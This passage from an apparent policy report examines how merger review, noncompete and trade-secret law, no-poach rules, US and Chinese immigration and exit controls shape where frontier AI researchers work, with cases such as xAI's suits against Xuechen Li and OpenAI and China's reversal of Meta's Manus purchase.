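One argument for review is consistency. A company usually has to report buying a startup for $134 million, but may not have to report paying billions to license a startup's technology and hire 90% of its staff. Nvidia could weaken a competitor either way, so it is hard to see why only one type of deal should require a report. Review is also much milder than a ban. The CMA's formal inquiry into Microsoft–Inflection took seven weeks, and most reported deals in the United States pass without a long investigation.

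Opponents of reviewing these deals worry that engineers would have to wait for a government's permission to change jobs. If the wait lasted a year, some would go elsewhere, and the startup might run out of money. Investors also need ways to sell their stakes. Few startups ever list on a stock market, so a fund that expects regulators to delay or block sales to large companies may put less money into new startups. Reviews meant to protect competition could then leave the large companies with fewer competitors.

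Regulators could avoid most interference with ordinary job changes by requiring a report only when the new employer also pays the old one more than the usual threshold. Every signed license-and-hire deal with a published price in the table of main deals would qualify, but Meta's hiring of individual researchers from OpenAI wouldn't. Buyers could respond by hiring the team and paying the startup nothing, which would be worse for its investors and remaining staff. Many would hesitate because they want the license and because founders care about their reputation with investors, as Coyle and Polsky found with acquihires. Buyers would be more likely to keep paying if the review took weeks rather than a year.

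## Can an employer stop a researcher from joining a rival?

Even if governments reviewed every license-and-hire deal, a researcher could still resign and join a rival on her own. To stop her, an employer has to rely on her contract and trade-secret law, and how much they restrict her depends on where she works. In California, where most frontier developers are based, an employer can rarely keep her from joining a competitor unless she takes confidential files. In Britain or China, it may be able to keep her away for a year or more.

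### Noncompetes

If a researcher ignores her noncompete, her old employer can ask a court for an injunction, an order that forbids her to do the new job. Where noncompetes are legal, judges usually consider whether the employer has something legitimate to protect, such as secrets, and whether the ban lasts longer or covers more jobs than necessary.

A court can impose a partial ban. In 2005 Microsoft sued when Kai-Fu Lee, a speech-recognition researcher, left to open Google's office in China. A judge in Washington State let Lee recruit staff for Google but temporarily barred him from working on search and speech technology. The companies settled before trial.

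| Place | Can an employer enforce a noncompete against a highly paid researcher? |
|---|---|
| California | No |
| Washington State | Yes, until June 30, 2027 |
| Massachusetts | Yes, usually for up to a year, with half pay or other agreed compensation |
| Florida | Yes, for up to four years under a 2025 law |
| United Kingdom | Yes, if a court finds the terms reasonable |
| China | Yes, for up to two years, with monthly compensation |

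California has banned noncompetes since 1872. Since January 2024 the state has also treated noncompetes signed elsewhere as void, and workers can sue an employer that tries to enforce one. The main exception allows owners who sell a business to promise the buyer they won't compete. A company that buys a startup outright can therefore hold the founders to a noncompete, but one that only licenses the technology may find this harder.

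Courts elsewhere don't have to follow California's rule. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order that kept a former executive of the betting company DraftKings from competing anywhere in the United States for a year, even though he had taken a job in California. A researcher who moves from Boston to California may therefore have to win her case in Massachusetts.

Washington State matters because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there. In March 2026, its governor signed a ban that will void all noncompetes from June 30, 2027, regardless of when they were signed, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington State Dramatically Expands Noncompete Ban* (2026). The ban won't apply to cases filed before that date, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Washington State Bans Almost All Noncompetes* (2026) notes. Until then, state law protects only employees who earn less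 than $126,858.83 a year, a threshold reported in National Law Review's *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape* (2026). AI researchers generally earn far more. WorldatWork, an association for pay specialists, counts Washington as the seventh state with a comprehensive ban.

The United States has no national ban on noncompetes. The FTC issued one in April 2024, and opponents sued almost immediately (Techdirt, *FTC Bans Non-Competes, Sparks Instant Lawsuit*, 2024). That August, a federal judge in Texas struck it down in *Ryan v. FTC*, ruling that the agency lacked the authority to issue it. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025, though it can still challenge individual employers' contracts. The rule was still unenforceable in October 2026, when Representative Ro Khanna introduced a bill to limit noncompetes for lower-paid workers, according to EconoTimes'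 *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026). The bill's reported cutoff is $100,000 a year, so it would not help frontier researchers.

China allows noncompetes for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who know secrets. The employer has to pay the employee every month that the restriction lasts. If the contract doesn't specify an amount, courts generally set it at 30% of the employee's average monthly pay over the previous year. An engineer who earned 100,000 yuan a month would get 30,000 a month, or 720,000 yuan over the two-year maximum.

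### Garden leave

A researcher on garden leave has resigned but remains an employee through a long notice period. Her employer keeps paying her but gives her no work and cuts off her access to its systems. She can't join a competitor because she is still an employee.

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used noncompetes of up to a year for some staff in Britain and continued to pay them during that period. Six months was common for people working on its Gemini models, and some senior researchers had a year. Google said it used noncompetes selectively.

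AI research moves quickly, so if a researcher has to wait a year before starting her new job, much of what she knows about a particular training run could be out of date by then. She also loses a year of experiments.

Paying a researcher to stay at home costs her employer little. Suppose she earns $3 million a year and knows something that would cost the employer $200 million if it reached a rival. A year's pay is worthwhile if there is more than a 1.5% chance that she would otherwise pass it on.

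In 2023 Britain's previous government proposed limiting noncompetes to three months, but it never passed a law. In November 2025 the current government asked for views on options including a cap on the length of noncompetes, a complete ban, and a ban only for workers paid below a certain salary. A cap wouldn't necessarily shorten garden leave, which the 2023 proposal left alone. DeepMind could respond to a cap by writing longer notice periods into its contracts.

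California employers can offer a departing researcher a year's pay not to work, but they would struggle to make her accept it, because a contract that forced her to wait would work much like a noncompete.

### Bans on recruiting colleagues

A nonsolicitation clause lets a researcher join a rival but bars her from recruiting her old colleagues, often for a year. But if a former colleague contacts her first to ask for a job, that may not count as solicitation, and the employer will rarely know who made the first contact.

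California courts have struck down several of these clauses since 2018. But employees there still owe their employer loyalty until they leave, and recruiting a team before resigning can be very expensive. Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project in 2016 to start a rival company, and Google accused him of luring colleagues away. Arbitrators found that he had broken his contract and competed unfairly, and in 2020 a court confirmed that he owed $179 million.

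### Making it expensive to leave

An employer can also let a researcher leave but make her forfeit some of her pay. She loses her unvested shares and perhaps her signing bonus, and if she joins a competitor, she may also have to give up benefits she has already earned.

Delaware's Supreme Court made that last penalty much easier to impose in 2024. It ruled that companies may generally withhold promised benefits from people who compete with them, without a judge first asking whether the terms are reasonable. The court reasoned that these people remain free to compete if they accept the loss, though the prospect of losing $50 million may still deter them.

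Washington's new law treats an agreement as a noncompete if it makes a worker "return, repay, or forfeit any right, benefit, or compensation" for taking up lawful work, as quoted in Parsons Behle's *Washington State Noncompete Ban to Take Effect June 30, 2027*. The law probably still allows ordinary vesting, because a worker who leaves loses her unvested shares even if she retires.

California has long barred employers from canceling earned benefits because someone joined a competitor. For contracts signed since January 2026, it also limits how much of a signing bonus an employer can reclaim when someone leaves early. The contract can set a period of up to two years, and the employer can reclaim only the share of the bonus for the time not served. Someone who leaves six months into a two-year period could owe three-quarters of her bonus, and her new employer may well pay it for her.

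OpenAI has used vested shares as leverage too. Departing employees risked losing theirs if they didn't sign a promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice in May 2024, after the news site Vox reported it. The promise wouldn't have kept anyone from joining a rival, but the threat shows how much pressure an employer can apply when its staff hold most of their wealth in its shares.

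### Why the law protects secrets but not skill

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it isn't generally known, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights and unpublished training methods easily qualify, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Under federal law, someone misappropriates a trade secret by knowingly acquiring it through improper means, or by disclosing or using it without the owner's consent.

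General skill isn't a trade secret. A researcher might know the exact proportions of data that went into her employer's latest model, and also be good at noticing when a promising result comes from a bug. The employer can forbid her to disclose the proportions, even if she has memorized them, but it can't forbid her to use her skill at noticing bugs. She developed that skill at university and in several jobs, and if a court treated it as one employer's property, she could never do the same work for anyone else. She also wouldn't know how to obey a court order not to use it.

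Much tacit knowledge falls in between. A detailed record of a failed training method can be a trade secret, because it would save a competitor the expense of repeating the failure. But a researcher who remembers the failure can hardly forget it and propose the same method at her next job. She may steer her new team away from it without revealing anything, and her old employer would find this almost impossible to detect.

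Some American courts have handled this problem with a doctrine called inevitable disclosure. In 1995 a federal appeals court in Chicago kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker Oats for several months because he could hardly do the job without drawing on PepsiCo's plans. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that California rejects the doctrine because it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a noncompete.

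### xAI's lawsuits

The best-known test of these rules involves Xuechen Li, one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, the company now called SpaceXAI. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li sold about $7 million of company shares in the summer of 2025. On July 25, the day he received the last of the money, he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage, renaming and compressing them to hide the copying. He had accepted a job at OpenAI and resigned three days later. xAI alleges that he later admitted the copying in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing.

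xAI sued him in August 2025. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Judge Rita Lin barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. He couldn't even discuss generative AI with OpenAI's staff. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. An employer in California had therefore kept an engineer from a rival without a noncompete, but only because it had evidence that he took files.

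Li also faced a criminal investigation. Beck Reed Riden reports that FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and that he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself when xAI demanded information. Stealing trade secrets can bring up to ten years in prison. The risk of prison probably deters researchers from copying files more than the risk of a lawsuit does, particularly researchers rich enough to pay damages.

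In September 2025 xAI separately sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring eight xAI employees as part of a scheme to get secrets. One of them, Jimmy Fraiture, allegedly copied source code to his own device about a month before starting at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that he had deleted the material before joining.

Judge Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, in a ruling quoted by Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). She had explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026) that if a company were liable whenever a new hire had secretly taken files from a previous job, it would face a lawsuit even if it knew nothing of the files and nobody used them. xAI had kept Li from ever working at OpenAI, so he couldn't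 have used anything there, which weakened xAI's case against the company.

xAI tried again with a complaint about a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On June 15 Judge Lin dismissed that version for good. Asking candidates about their past work is routine, she wrote, and a different ruling would "potentially expose employers to liability any time they inquire", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI was still suing Li separately. It has also appealed against the dismissal, and argued in August that the judge had set "an impossibly high bar" for such cases, MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reported.

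xAI's complaint has some force. It needs OpenAI's internal records to show that OpenAI used its secrets, but it can't demand those records unless its case survives the first stage. Outsiders can sometimes infer theft from a competitor's speed. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars that Beck Reed Riden describes, a startup demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after its founder had left a rival, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently so fast. This would be harder to show for a large AI developer, which releases better models every few months anyway. Still, the ruling seems right on the facts xAI offered. Eight people moving to a competitor around the same time is normal in this industry.

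### More lawsuits

Apple brought a larger case in July 2026, although it concerns hardware, when it sued OpenAI and two former employees. According to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026), one of the former employees allegedly kept his work laptop and used a login flaw to download dozens of confidential files. In August Apple claimed that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

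OpenAI countersued Apple on November 27, accusing it of learning OpenAI's secrets by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI says that 400 people have left Apple to join it and that Apple's lawsuit is meant to scare others out of leaving. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reported that Apple denies the counterclaims.

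Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* expect companies to keep filing trade secret suits, partly because other legal protection for AI technology is weak. A suit can help an employer keep researchers even if the employer loses the case, because the prospect of the FBI or a rival's lawyers examining their phones may deter them from leaving. The new employer may also withdraw its offer, as OpenAI did with Li.

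### Why employers can't agree not to hire from each other

In the United States, the Sherman Act, the main law against cartels, prohibits employers from agreeing not to recruit each other's staff, unless the agreement is a reasonable part of a genuine joint project. A company may still decide on its own not to recruit a partner's engineers.

In the 2000s, Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit and Pixar had agreements not to approach one another's employees with job offers. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer in 2007, Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, complained to Eric Schmidt, his counterpart at Google, and Google fired the recruiter. Facebook refused to join and kept hiring from Google.

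The Justice Department sued the six companies in September 2010, and they agreed to stop. About 64,000 engineers and other technical staff then brought a class action. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe offered $324.5 million, which the judge rejected as too low, and they paid $415 million in 2015. The settlements came to about $6,800 per worker before legal fees. The workers' expert had estimated their losses at roughly $3 billion, or $47,000 each.

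The agreements harmed even engineers who didn't want to move, because an unexpected offer shows people what they could earn and forces their employer to respond. Meta's offers in 2025 had this effect, and OpenAI paid bonuses even to people Meta had probably never called. A similar secret agreement between the two companies would have saved OpenAI that money.

### What noncompetes do to mobility and innovation

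Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, used differences in noncompete law to explain why Silicon Valley overtook the technology companies along Route 128, near Boston. Both regions had strong universities and a head start in electronics. Massachusetts enforced noncompetes and California didn't, so engineers in California moved more freely and carried knowledge between companies. Gilson argued that although each California employer wanted to keep its own staff, all of them gained because none could enforce a noncompete. His argument is persuasive but rests on two regions that also differed in many other ways.

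Michigan provided a better test in 1985, when its legislature rewrote the state's antitrust law and, apparently by accident, repealed a ban on noncompetes. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers in Michigan and in states that still didn't enforce noncompetes, before and after the repeal. After accounting for the car industry's troubles, they found that inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states. It fell most among people with narrow technical specialties or skills tied to their employer, which describes many frontier researchers.

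That study measured job moves and didn't establish whether innovation suffered. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examined that question using changes in state law between 1991 and 2014. An average-sized move toward stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16–19% over the next ten years. Patents are an imperfect measure of AI innovation because developers keep many of their best methods secret. Few of the legal changes happened by chance, so the states may also have differed in ways the economists couldn't fully measure.

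Some evidence also supports employers' case for noncompetes. A company has less reason to train someone who may soon use the training elsewhere. *Consider This* (Starr, 2019) found that workers in states with average enforcement of noncompetes received 14% more training than those in states with none, though their hourly wages were about 4% lower. *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2024) found that stricter enforcement led established companies in knowledge-intensive industries to invest more, but also led fewer people to start new ones.

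Employers may also withhold information from staff they can't stop from leaving. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI let employees discuss some projects only with colleagues who had clearance. If researchers can't share results, they may repeat each other's failed experiments. Enforceable noncompetes might make a developer more willing to share knowledge internally, although OpenAI was also worried about foreign spies, whom noncompetes wouldn't stop.

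The case for letting researchers change jobs freely looks stronger in AI. Developers in California can't enforce noncompetes, yet they spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute, so the fear of losing staff clearly hasn't stopped them from investing. Researchers who leave can't take the data centers with them. The training that matters most is the chance to run large experiments, which a developer has to give its researchers anyway if it wants results.

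The employer's best case is for a short restriction at full pay, covering people who know the details of an unreleased model. Having to pay for each month it kept someone idle would give the employer a reason to let most people go straight to their next job. Britain's garden leave comes close to this, but full pay alone won't keep the leave short when an employer can protect a secret worth $200 million by paying a researcher $3 million.

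## How do immigration and exit rules affect where AI researchers work?

Garden leave can delay a researcher's move by a year, but a government can prevent it by refusing her a visa or barring her from leaving her country. Visa rules matter a great deal to frontier developers because many of the researchers they want to hire grew up in other countries. All 11 researchers that Mark Zuckerberg named in his June 2025 memo were immigrants to the United States, and seven came from China, according to *The New York Times*.

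### Where top researchers come from

Nobody keeps a register of top AI researchers, so analysts count people who publish conference papers. The best-known count is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It sampled authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and classed them as roughly the top 20% of researchers because NeurIPS accepts only about a fifth to a quarter of submitted papers. It used the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin.

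*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives more of the tracker's figures. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives the 38% in the table.

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Worked at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Worked at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
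| Worked outside the country of their first degree | 55% | 42% |
| Of those at US institutions, took first degree in China | 27% | 38% |
| Of those at US institutions, took first degree in the US | 31% | 37% |

The American share fell, but the conference grew from 1,428 papers to 2,671. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number working in the United States rose by about a third, and the number in China became almost five times as large. Some of that growth may be due to a slightly higher acceptance rate.

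The trend has continued. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analyzed every paper accepted in 2024 and 2025 and found that China had become the largest regional contributor to NeurIPS. They counted papers, so their result doesn't show where the papers' authors grew up.

Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined whether Chinese researchers already in the United States were leaving. Of the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked or studied at US institutions, 87 were still at US institutions six years later, ten had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere. This is close to the long-run stay rate of about 90% for Chinese doctoral students, even though the period included a pandemic, visa delays and several espionage prosecutions that collapsed.

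But the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). For every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the second-latest year and 11 in the latest. Stanford counted a much broader group than NeurIPS authors, and delays in recording moves could explain part of the sudden drop. Fortune (2026) noted that more researchers still enter the country than leave it.

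India has a similar pattern on a smaller scale. It sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country, according to ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026). But MacroPolo found that a fifth of top Indian researchers worked in India in 2022, up from almost none in 2019.

All the conference counts miss some of the people frontier developers compete for hardest, because those people publish little.

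### How a researcher gets permission to work in the United States

| Route | What it allows | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Student work permission | Up to three years of work after a US science or engineering degree | She needs a student visa and a US degree first |
| H-1B visa | Three years of skilled work, usually renewable to six | A yearly cap of 85,000 and a lottery |
| O-1 visa | Up to three years of work, renewable, with no cap | She has to prove "extraordinary ability" |
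| Employment-based green card | Permanent residence | A limit on each country of birth, with long queues |

Many foreign researchers come to study and then look for a job, so student visa refusals stop some people at the start. Since 2020, for example, the US government has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students from universities that it links to China's military.

A foreign graduate who joins a company normally needs an H-1B visa before her student permission expires. Universities and nonprofit research institutes are exempt from the annual cap on these visas, but a researcher who leaves one of them for a company usually has to enter the lottery for capped visas. Until 2026 every entry had the same chance. Under a rule that took effect that February, an applicant in the highest of four wage bands gets four entries in the draw and one in the lowest band gets one, according to the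 law firm Dickinson Wright's *2026 H-1B Employer Punch List* (2026).

The Department of Homeland Security estimated that this would raise the chance of selection from about 30% to 61% for the highest band and cut it to 15% for the lowest. A graduate with three years of work permission can usually enter three times. Her chance of winning at least once is:

Old rule: 1 − 0.70³ ≈ 66%

New rule, highest wage band: 1 − 0.39³ ≈ 94%

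The wage bands compare pay within one occupation and area, and frontier developers pay far above the top of the scale. The new visa lottery therefore favors them over startups that pay mostly in shares, because it counts only wages.

The O-1 visa has no lottery. An applicant without a major international prize has to meet at least three of eight criteria, which include published work, original contributions, judging other people's research and high pay. A famous researcher can do this easily. A young engineer at a secretive company may have few papers, but her salary can count toward the three.

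Green cards are the hardest stage for people born in India or China. The US government issues about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for spouses and children, and people born in any one country can normally receive at most 7% of them. In October 2025, it was processing Indian applicants in the main category for people with advanced degrees only if they had joined the queue before April 2013. Researchers with outstanding records can use a faster category, but Indians and Chinese faced a queue there too.

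A researcher waiting for a green card can keep renewing her H-1B, and another company can hire her without entering her in the lottery again. Starting her own company is riskier, because if it fails she has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. Green card queues therefore help large developers keep staff who might otherwise become competitors, at no cost to the developers.

### The $100,000 fee

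On September 19, 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 with a new H-1B petition. They had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

The White House's proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), covers petitions for workers outside the United States. It doesn't cover renewals or foreign students already in the country, who receive a large share of new H-1Bs (Reuters, *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year*, 2026). The government can also exempt a person, a company or a whole industry if it decides the hiring is in the national interest, but in October 2025 it said it would grant individual exemptions extremely rarely.

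The fee is a bigger obstacle for universities, which train researchers, than for the frontier developers that later compete to hire them. It is less than Anthropic's average cost of employing one person for a month. But a university hiring a postdoctoral researcher from abroad on a $70,000 salary would have to pay more than a year's salary before she started work.

Three groups of opponents sued, with different results:

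| Case | Latest result |
|---|---|
| Twenty states, in Massachusetts | Judge struck down the fee on June 8, 2026; the appeals court refused on July 24 to suspend the ruling |
| US Chamber of Commerce, in Washington, D.C. | Judge upheld the fee in December 2025; the appeals court heard the case in March 2026 |
| Employers and workers, in California | Judge granted part of a request to block the fee on September 30, 2026; the government appealed |

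The Massachusetts judge, Leo Sorokin, ruled that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorized. His decision applies nationwide, according to IANS's *White House Vows to Appeal Ruling Striking Down $100K H-1B Fee* (2026). The White House replied that the president has clear authority to restrict the entry of any group of foreigners. The government couldn't collect the fee, but in September Trump extended it until September 21, 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). The Massachusetts order was still in force in late October, according to IANS's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* (2026).

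Few employers ever paid the $100,000 H-1B fee, but it may still have changed who applies. PTI's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) mentions a reported 92% fall in registrations by large IT outsourcing firms, the companies that critics of the program complain about most. The weighted lottery, which also disadvantages lower-paid staff, started in the same season, so the fall can't be due to the fee alone.

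### What companies do when they can't get visas

The best evidence comes from before the AI boom. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024), the economist Britta Glennon studied American multinational companies after the cap on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Companies that had relied heavily on the visas increased employment at their foreign offices by about 27% more than companies that had relied on them less.

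The companies that used visas heavily might have expanded abroad anyway, so Glennon also looked at years in which the government allocated visas by lottery, which meant that companies fell short at random. Companies hired about 0.4 people abroad for each visa they failed to get, and the most international companies hired about 0.9. The jobs went mainly to Canada, India and China.

A country that refuses 100 engineers therefore doesn't create 100 jobs for its own citizens. Other lottery studies differ on how many it does create. Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022) found that companies that won an extra H-1B mostly hired fewer other workers and didn't patent noticeably more. Mahajan and colleagues (2024) found that companies that won grew without replacing many American-born workers.

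Frontier developers can probably move research abroad more easily than the companies Glennon studied, because a researcher in London can run experiments in a data center in Texas. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it had hired three Google DeepMind researchers in Zurich and would open an office there. Reuters reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was moving to expand in India as visas became harder to get. But the people who choose the largest experiments often work closely together, and a developer that puts them in different countries may get less value from their work.

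### Other countries' offers

China introduced its K visa on October 1, 2025, less than two weeks after Trump announced the fee, although the Chinese government had approved the visa in August. It is for young people with science and technology degrees, and applicants don't need a Chinese employer to sponsor them. According to the official description, holders can take part in exchanges, research and business activities, but it was unclear whether they could take ordinary jobs. Many Chinese people objected online that the country's own graduates couldn't find work.

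China's K visa probably matters little for frontier AI, because the researchers China is most likely to attract are Chinese citizens abroad, who don't need a visa. Chinese companies recruit them directly. Ant Group, Taobao and the video company Kuaishou had stands at the NeurIPS AI conference in 2025 to attract returnees, according to KrASIA. Yao Shunyu, a well-known researcher, had recently moved from OpenAI to Tencent.

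Canada tried to recruit people from the American immigration queue in July 2023 by offering open work permits to 10,000 H-1B holders, and applications reached that limit within two days. In its November 2025 budget, it promised a faster route for H-1B holders and up to C$1.7 billion to recruit researchers from abroad. The European Union announced a €500 million recruitment program in May 2025, and Britain followed in June with a £54 million fund to bring in 60 to 80 researchers across all sciences.

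The British fund provides roughly £700,000 to £900,000 per person over five years for research and moving costs. Meta reportedly offered individual researchers more than a hundred times as much. Countries can compete for students and university scientists with funding on the British scale, but they can't match a frontier developer's pay or compute. They may do better by making it easy for a frontier developer to open an office there.

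### Limits on leaving China

Chinese law lets the authorities stop citizens from going abroad if their departure might harm national security. Most of what is known about its use on AI staff comes from the press. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, but had not formally banned it. The officials reportedly worried that travelers might reveal secrets, or that the US might detain them to gain leverage in negotiations. *The Information* reported soon afterward that DeepSeek, which makes some of China's strongest models, and its parent company were holding some employees' passports.

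Beijing acted more openly against Meta's purchase of Manus, which makes an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022, then turned Manus into a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion and said the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

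| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | China's commerce ministry announces a review of the deal | Official |
| March 2026 | China stops two of Manus's founders from leaving the country | Reported by the *Financial Times* |
| April 2026 | China blocks the deal on national security grounds | Official |
| June 2026 | Meta cuts Manus off from its data; the founders seek $1 billion to buy it back | Reported |
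| August 11, 2026 | Manus tells users that it is becoming independent again | Company statement |
| By early September 2026 | The founders run Manus again | Company statement |
| September 2026 | Tencent may become the largest shareholder | Reported |

*Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) is the June report. *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) described the outcome in September, when it was still unclear who would own the company.

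Meta, an American company, bought Manus, a Singapore company, and China reversed the deal about eight months after it closed. If the *Financial Times* report is right, China could do so partly because Manus's founders were in China and couldn't leave. The reversal can't undo whatever Meta learned from Manus's staff in those months. An American court, by contrast, would struggle to send Groq's engineers back from Nvidia.

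Manus built an application and didn't train frontier models, so China lost little frontier know-how in the sale. The government may have cared more about setting an example for other companies. Chinese founders now know that moving to Singapore doesn't put their company beyond Beijing's reach, and American buyers have a reason to avoid such companies. But the case also gives founders a reason to leave China earlier, before they have a product or staff there. A Chinese researcher in California may hesitate to go home if she thinks she won't be able to leave again. Nobody has measured how many people these rules keep in China or how many they keep away.

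### What DeepSeek's staff show

If a country can train enough good researchers at home, other countries' visa rules matter much less to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a useful test case. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's five main papers. Of the 201 authors with usable records, 111 (55%) had studied and worked only in China. Another 49 (about a quarter) had spent time at an American institution, most for only a year.

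The study shows that most of a near-frontier team can come from Chinese universities. It doesn't measure how important the team's American experience was, because a list of authors gives an intern the same weight as the person who chose the training method. DeepSeek's China-trained staff also used American-designed chips and built on research that Google and others had published.

Other Chinese developers have relied more on returnees. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. He is one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who moved to China. Moonshot's Kimi models are among the best with downloadable weights.

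A smaller country probably couldn't copy DeepSeek's reliance on domestic hiring. Almost half of the authors in MacroPolo's 2022 sample had earned their first degree in China, so a Chinese company can hire only at home and still choose from an enormous pool.

### Should governments let more researchers in?

People who favor openness argue that keeping a researcher in the United States also keeps them from working for a rival. Their best evidence is the 87 who stayed. The careers of the ten who went to China show what a rival can gain, as two founded startups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. Qian Xuesen, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, is an extreme case from history. He lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of being a communist. The US held him for five years and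 then let him go to China, where he led the development of its missiles.

DeepSeek weakens this argument. China now trains so many researchers that losing a few hundred to the United States no longer leaves it short. The remaining benefit, which is still large, is the work those researchers do for the United States.

Supporters of restriction worry about espionage. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and data centers while working with companies in China. A theft like this could help a rival more than several returning researchers would.

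But a visa ban is a crude way to prevent theft. Keeping out all 100 researchers in the Carnegie sample would have stopped ten from taking American experience to China, but the United States would also have lost the 87 who stayed. A ban also wouldn't stop hackers or American citizens who sell secrets. Better security inside the companies would protect against all of these threats. Suspicion of Chinese researchers also does harm. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, which Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

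The other argument for restriction is that employers use the H-1B to replace Americans with "lower-paid, lower-skilled labor", which is the official reason for the fee in the Federal Register's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025). Doran and colleagues' finding that winning companies hired fewer other workers gives the argument some support for the ordinary technology jobs that make up most of the program. The argument is hard to apply to frontier researchers, whose employers pay them more than almost anyone else in the country.

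The case for admitting researchers with strong records is therefore much better than the case for keeping them out, and the O-1 and the weighted lottery already favor them. Decisions about students are harder, because a government that wants the best researchers of 2035 has to admit many students now without knowing which will become good researchers, and some will go home.

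## How long do hired researchers stay, and what do they take when they leave?

A researcher with a secure visa and no enforceable noncompete can leave whenever she likes. A company that pays billions for a team therefore can't know how long its members will stay, and research on ordinary acquisitions suggests that many acquired employees leave within a year.

### People who arrive through an acquisition

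*Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) uses US Census records to compare two groups of workers who joined the same companies between 1990 and 2011. About 230,000 joined when those companies bought their employers, 3,700 young high-tech firms. Another 1.6 million were hired in the ordinary way. Kim matched the two groups by earnings, age and gender, and left out founders and the earliest employees because they may have had a say in the sale.

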